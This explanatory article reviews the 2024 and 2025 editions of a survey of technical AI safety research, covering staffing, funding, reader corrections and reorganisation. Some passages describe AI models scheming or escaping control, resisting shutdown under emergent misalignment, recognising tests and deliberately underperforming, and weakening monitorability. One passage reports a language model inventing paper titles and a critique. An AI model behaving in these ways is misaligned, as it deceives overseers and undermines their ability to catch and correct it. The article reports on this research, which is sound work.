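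The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the organisation best known for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how a very capable one would behave. It had worked on this for years, but by 2024 it was a governance organisation and therefore outside the review's scope. The review listed MIRI's agent foundations work in the Graveyard, its section for discontinued work, and noted that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere. Their work can therefore still appear in entries under other names.

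The Graveyard includes OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, fourteen former staff and "the name" of the Superalignment team, but not that team's agenda. The agenda has an active entry, "Automated Alignment Research", with an estimated 10–50 people, compared with about 30 in 2023. But Leike is one of the three people named in that entry and also one of the fourteen former staff in the Graveyard. The entry describes an idea that people were still pursuing, and is little evidence of whether OpenAI had a team for it.

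### Staff estimates

The estimates of full-time equivalent staff suggest growth in some of the largest areas, but few of them are precise enough to measure it.

| Entry | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evals | 13 at ARC Evals, about 50 elsewhere | 100+ |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 80? | 100+ |
| FAR | 10 | 25 |
| Apollo Research | 14 | 10–50 |
| EleutherAI interpretability | About 12, plus about 50 part-time volunteers | 6 |
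| Krueger lab | 12 | 1–10 |

The clearest increase in staff is at FAR, a nonprofit that studies how robust AI systems are to attack, because both editions give a single number. Evals probably grew too, although the 2024 figure includes the safety institutes and Apollo, which also have their own entries. The interpretability entries overlap as well. The team called the main one a catch-all, and some of its researchers also appear under sparse autoencoders, which has a separate staff estimate of 10–50.

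The range given for Apollo is consistent with anything from a small loss of staff to more than a tripling. The apparent collapse in EleutherAI's staff probably reflects a change in what the review team counted, since the 2024 entry names six people and leaves out the volunteers. David Krueger moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and the team put his Cambridge lab in the review's Graveyard section.

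The 2024 list is less informative than the 2023 list about staff numbers at some of the biggest groups. Google DeepMind's alignment team had an estimate of about 40 people in 2023 but only a question mark in 2024. The 2024 figure for OpenAI's Safety Systems team is 80, but according to the entry, many of those people work on preventing offensive language or copyright violations.

### Who paid for the work

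Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are each named in about fifteen of the 2024 entries. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FAR, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Redwood, Apollo and the security group Palisade all received money from both. If either funder changed its priorities, it could affect much of the independent part of the field at once.

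EA Funds and Manifund mostly supported smaller projects. Governments paid for the safety institutes and some of the work on guaranteed safe AI, and the large companies paid for their own teams. A few groups, including Conjecture, the interpretability company Leap and the consultancy AE Studio, relied on investors or business income.

The 2023 edition recorded money on a line called "resources", which could include income, grants, computing power or a guess. In the 2024 edition, this line became "publicly-announced funding 2023-4".

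| Organisation or programme | "Resources", 2023 list | Publicly announced funding, 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | $1.5m (2022 income) | $10.3m |
| CAIS | $10.6m (whole organisation) | $9.8m |
| Redwood Research | $5.3m (whole organisation, previous year) | $6.4m |
| Apollo Research | More than $2m | $4.9m |
| Timaeus | $145,000 | $700,050 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | No figure | $16m |
| US AI Safety Institute | No figure | $10m, plus some support from its parent agency |
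| National Science Foundation programme | No figure | $18m |

The difference between the two funding columns is not a reliable measure of growth, because the figures can cover different periods and count money differently. FAR's first figure, $1.5m, is what it received in 2022, while its second, $10.3m, is what funders announced over two later years. Half the second figure is still more than three times the 2022 income, but funders often announce a grant in one year and pay it out over several. FAR probably did grow a great deal, as its staff numbers suggest, but the $8.8m difference is not a yearly increase.

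Comparing the 2023 and 2024 funding figures directly can make an agenda look as if it lost nearly all its money. The 2023 review listed $12.2m for reward learning, which studies how a machine can learn what people want, but that was the 2021 budget of the entire Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The 2024 entry lists "more than $1500". Adding up the figures for a single year can also count the same money twice. Redwood's $5.3m appeared under two agendas in 2023 because both entries used the whole organisation's budget.

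Even for one institution, a funding figure can depend heavily on what its source includes. The review lists $16m for the UK institute, while the Centre for Future Generations lists £100 million, secured until 2030, which is roughly eight times as much. A total that runs to 2030 should be larger than one for 2023–4, but the review does not explain what its figure covers.

The National Science Foundation's programme has more announced funding than any other entry except Anthropic's. It pays academics to apply established safety engineering to AI, in areas such as autonomous vehicles. The entry lists only Open Philanthropy as a funder, although the programme is run jointly with the NSF, a US government agency. Its staff estimate is "10+", no more than the estimate for Timaeus, which had about a twenty-fifth of the money.

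The 2024 review lists $4 billion for Anthropic, with the warning "safety fraction unknown". All the other dollar amounts in the list add up to just under $100m, so if 3% of Anthropic's money went to safety, it would exceed that total. The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI give no amounts. The funding lines are therefore a fair guide to which philanthropists support which nonprofits, but not to how much money the field has.

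### The team's account of the year

The editorial describes a continued "turn towards control instead of alignment". AI control is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are misaligned and trying to do so. The staff estimates do not show this turn, since Redwood's entry went from about ten people to nine, but Apollo did publish control work in 2024. The review also changed its description of "Control the thing" from affecting a model's behaviour to detecting and quashing misbehaviour, though this wording is better evidence of how the review team saw the field than of what researchers were doing.

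The evidence for a move into governance is stronger. MIRI had changed its purpose, and the team thought the new safety institutes were doing well. The British institute had survived a change of government, and the team thought the American one might too. This was despite the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The editorial also discussed safety cases, which combine governance with technical work. Failure to make a convincing case for releasing a system would be an agreed reason to stop, but if good cases proved easy to make, developers could use them to justify relying on AI to supervise other AI.

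Third, the team observed that parts of AI safety had become mainstream. This had made academic work harder to find and had brought organised opposition, though the team did not think the dispute had become party-political yet.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through problems in writing before it answered, and its training involved more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Much of the older theory of AI safety had assumed agents trained that way, and had come to seem less relevant once language models became dominant. The review's editorial expressed unease about the change in models and warned that the safety properties people saw in language models "are not set in stone and might be lost". Its two examples were that their training had previously involved little reinforcement learning and that their written reasoning was still at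 least partly faithful to how they reached their answers.

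## How readers responded and how the 2025 edition reorganised the list

The 2024 review got a smaller response from LessWrong readers than the 2023 list it updated. About ten months after publication, it had 197 karma (the site's score for readers' votes) and 35 comments, according to the profile page of Leech's account, technicalities. The 2023 list had 348 karma and 73 comments. The drop need not mean that readers found the review less useful, since a second edition is less of a novelty.

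Commenters mostly valued having the whole field in one place, as Neel Nanda had with the first list. One reader who had recently moved into technical alignment called this "game-changing". The reader thought almost nothing was missing, but asked the team to add the reader's own unfunded project. Another had already sent several people to the 2023 list and wanted a current version because the field was changing fast.

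People also used the review to give career advice. Ten posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link back to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and four are comments in threads where people had asked for career advice. This fits the team's aim of helping new researchers learn their options, though the links can't show whether anyone chose a job because of the review.

One reader asked for a single-screen summary, perhaps a table with Dalrymple's alignment problems along one side. Another wanted a public file on GitHub where researchers could propose changes to their own entries. The 2025 edition partly met both requests. Its website, Shallow Review, groups agendas by problem, with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility. The team also put its data and code on GitHub.

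### Corrections

The most prominent omission was Steve Byrnes's work on how the brain produces social instincts, which had its own entry in 2023 and which he had continued since. Byrnes pointed this out in the comments, adding that "you can't cover everything", and linked to a summary of his year's research. A co-author then restored the entry under "Control the thing".

The researcher Alex Altair went through his group's entry line by line. The team had listed the group as "Altair agent foundations", and he asked them to use its new name, Dovetail Research. He also disagreed with two of the team's guesses:

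- **Problem:** the team thought the work could help with bargaining between people and superintelligent systems. Altair replied that he was not trying to solve most of the listed problems. He wanted to describe them formally, so that other people could avoid, postpone or solve them.
- **Target case:** the team had put "worst-case", and he said it was "definitely not" that, but pessimistic.

He gave the average staff for 2024 as two, which was within the team's range of 1–10, and Leech made the changes. One entry is too few to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that the labels, which the team had to infer, are less reliable than the names and papers.

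Other corrections were small. The spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, and a link on "boundaries", an attempt to define the separation between an agent and its surroundings, led to an old post. A more telling mistake came from the 2023 list, whose entries the team had carried over without checking every complaint about them. The team had listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of guaranteed safe AI, although Soares had written that he was only trying to restate the idea. A reader had reported this under the 2023 list and had to post the same correction under the new one.

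### What counts as a critique

The review also listed Adam Gleave of FAR as a critic of guaranteed safe AI. Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions of one group's theoretical work were achievable, and thought the more achievable work avoided the hard parts of the safety problem. A reader called Satron asked the review's team to remove the link to this criticism. Satron argued that Gleave had given no reasons for either judgement, so the link gave readers nothing to assess and diluted the more thoughtful critiques.

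One of the co-authors kept the link because Gleave was contributing to the project he doubted, but added Satron's objection in a footnote. Satron accepted this. The compromise makes sense if the critiques line is meant to show who disagrees with an agenda, since a supporter's doubts are informative even without an argument. They are less useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with the agenda. The later post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive. Both are about the limits of formal verification, a specific issue that defenders can address.

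The team's placement of Gleave's remarks was also a problem. He was discussing theoretical work supporting an "AI Scientist", a system that would model the world without acting as an agent. The 2025 edition gives this idea its own entry, "Scientist AI", separate from guaranteed safe AI. His doubts probably belong under that entry and may not apply to the rest of the older, broader agenda.

### Whether Superalignment survived

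One reader asked about the Graveyard's phrase "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'", wanting to know whether the team was gone as well as its name. The reader had the impression from press coverage that OpenAI had dissolved the team completely. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left, and Leike had claimed that the company was not providing the computing power it had promised. The reader had seen no new work from OpenAI on the team's stated goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

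A co-author replied that relevant work was continuing in OpenAI's Alignment Science group, with some of the same people, but mainly argued that researchers elsewhere were still pursuing the agenda. The reader agreed with this broader point and dropped the objection.

Evidence from the 2025 edition supports the broader claim better than the one about OpenAI. In the OpenAI entry, Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher. The 2025 edition lists Leike under Anthropic. Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Leike and Collin Burns had worked on, still has an entry, with four outputs for the year.

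### Whether control means giving up

The editorial's remark about a continued turn from alignment to control drew the most heated objection. One commenter wrote that the turn "seems like giving up", because nobody can permanently control a being that is cleverer than they are and wants to be free. The commenter also thought it unethical to try to control such a being. They argued that control works only because current models are not yet smarter than people, and that researchers were choosing it because they had lost hope of giving AI good values.

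Another reader answered that control widens the safety margin. Some future models will be only just capable of scheming or escaping, and safeguards give people a chance to catch them before a catastrophe. Safeguards also let people get useful work from more capable models than they could otherwise risk using. The reader expected models' usefulness for alignment research to grow faster than their capability, so being able to use even slightly more capable models could matter.

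The objector and the defender agree on more than their tone suggests, because the defence depends on making good use of the extra time that control provides, not on controlling a superintelligence. If work done under control produces good alignment methods before the models outgrow the safeguards, control will have helped solve the problem the objector cares about. Otherwise, people will have come to rely on systems they can no longer control. The exchange offered no evidence on which outcome is more likely.

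The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes control in terms close to the defender's, as the problem of getting useful work from "early transformative AIs" that are trying to subvert safety measures. A commenter on that edition raised a different worry, that control increases the danger by reducing the chance of "canaries", small failures that would warn people before a large one.

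### The December 2025 edition

For the new edition, Leech's team spent about two hours on each entry instead of one and searched far more systematically. The 2024 team had not named its search terms, but *Methodology*, a page on the 2025 website, lists them. The process had four main steps:

1. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong's posts on AI, several other people's lists of links and a year of Twitter.
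2. A language model discarded irrelevant links from more than 3,000 candidates and gave the rest provisional places in the list. The team also had to throw out papers on sequence alignment, an unrelated subject that their search for "alignment" had picked up.
3. The automated sorting made systematic omissions, so the team went through the filtered links again by hand and reclassified them.
4. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

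The resulting list has about 70 agendas. The team had previously divided the work into understanding models and controlling them. The new list instead separates black-box methods, which work with a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which use what happens inside the model. The old division depended on a researcher's purpose, which is harder to identify from a paper than the method is.

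Some work still doesn't fit the categories. Steering a model by altering its internal representations appears in the black-box branch as a run-time technique and in the white-box branch as activation engineering. Lie detectors are listed under white-box methods, although some use only a model's answers. The team admitted that the white-box branch "isn't very conceptually clean".

The branches differ greatly in size. The table adds up the outputs listed under each one, and some work appears in more than one place.

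| Branch in 2025 | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 222 |
| White-box safety | 202 |
| Evals | 183 |
| Theory | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | 62 |
| Labs | 54 |
| Make AI solve it | 25 |
| Safety by construction | 13 |

Evals were part of "Understand existing models" in 2024 but became their own branch in 2025 because there were so many. The *Evals* page separates tests of general capability, with 34 papers, from narrower ones, such as tests of how long an AI can work alone or what it knows about biological and chemical weapons. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models or induce bad behaviour, has 57 outputs, the most of any entry.

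The 2025 edition also has a branch for the large companies, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. The 2024 edition listed the first three under "miscellaneous". "Multi-agent first" collects work on how multiple AI systems, or AI systems and human institutions, behave together.

The team described the new agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", and the headings reflect this. ARC's entry became "Heuristic explanations", Transluce's became "AI explanations of AIs", and AE Studio's became "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". Such entries can include other people's work more easily, but they make it harder to look up what a particular group is doing, which was one of the list's original purposes.

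Some of the new entries reflect new research. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave much more widely, for example by giving harmful advice or resisting shutdown. The 2025 edition called this "a new agenda which quickly led to a stream of exciting work" and listed 17 outputs.

The numbers are harder to compare than before. The team stopped collecting public funding figures, although many entries still name funders. The estimate for ordinary post-training went from more than 1,000 people to more than 500 "in some sense", but both could be true because they are lower bounds. The entries returned to Ngo's term "average case", while the explanation of the labels kept the team's own term, "optimistic case".

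### More links, and how fast the field grew

The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Leech and his co-authors gave two reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the 2024 total to about 360 links. The remaining increase of more than 400 links suggests that the wider search mattered more than the field's growth, although other causes may have contributed. The comparison is rough because a field's output can grow faster than its workforce.

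Even the total is approximate, as the team wrote in the same account of its methods that about 700 links had made it into the review. It would be better to measure growth by counting organisations and staff, as McAleese, who co-wrote the 2024 review, did in a separate post.

### Invented titles in the AE Studio entry

After publication, a representative of AE Studio reported that the entry on its work gave invented titles for all three of its outputs, although the links were correct and the titles sounded like AE Studio's research. The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with an obvious placeholder for a link. The representative suspected that a language model had produced the errors and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

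The team had used language models to extract details such as titles, to sort links and to format the final text. According to *Methodology*, they gave the models one simple task at a time and closely reviewed the results. When another reader asked how much of the post AI had written, a co-author replied that the team had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to a note on how they had used AI. This is compatible with AE Studio's report, since the team could have written all the prose while a model filled in the titles. But the co-author's reply doesn't explain how the team missed the false entries when checking the results.

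The team, or someone acting for it, corrected the entry. On the website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* now lists three papers with named authors, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and no critique. The false critique was a more serious error than the wrong title, because a reader who follows a correct link will see the real title, whereas an invented critique suggests that someone has argued against the work. AE Studio noticed because the entry was about its own research. Errors about groups that never read their entries are less likely to be found.

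The team wrote that if the field keeps growing, a list this detailed will eventually be too much to compile by hand, even with help from language models, so they expect to need more automation. One of them told a commenter that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual" once they had recovered from the latest edition. Another developer has built *The Guardrail*, a daily service that collects new papers from arXiv, sorts them with a language model and ranks ten a week by significance and novelty. A feed like this can keep up with publications, but the review also has to decide which papers belong to the same line of research and what that research is for, which is harder.

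### Two warnings from the 2024 editorial

The 2024 editorial predicted that alignment tests with public questions would "probably quickly stop meaning anything". Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers can end up in the training data. A good score might then show only that a model has memorised the answers the testers want.

In the 2025 edition, Arb Research describes another reason to distrust tests. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might hide dangerous abilities during the test. The edition lists 11 outputs on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, including whether they can recognise a test, and nine on whether they deliberately underperform. Keeping the questions secret would not solve this, because a model could recognise a test without having seen the questions before.

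The editorial also warned that more reinforcement learning could make language models lose some of their safety properties. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called the amount used for o1 "pretty worrying" and added that OpenAI's next such model, o3, involved even more. In a footnote, Vanessa Kosoy objected to the idea that older theories about reinforcement learning had ever become less relevant. She did not expect plain language models to transform the world, and thought that any that did would be doing reinforcement learning "under the hood".

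Later evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is consistent with the fear about lost safety properties. Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. These results alone don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, but they matter for the dispute about control because the argument for a wider safety margin assumes that people can still catch a misbehaving model.
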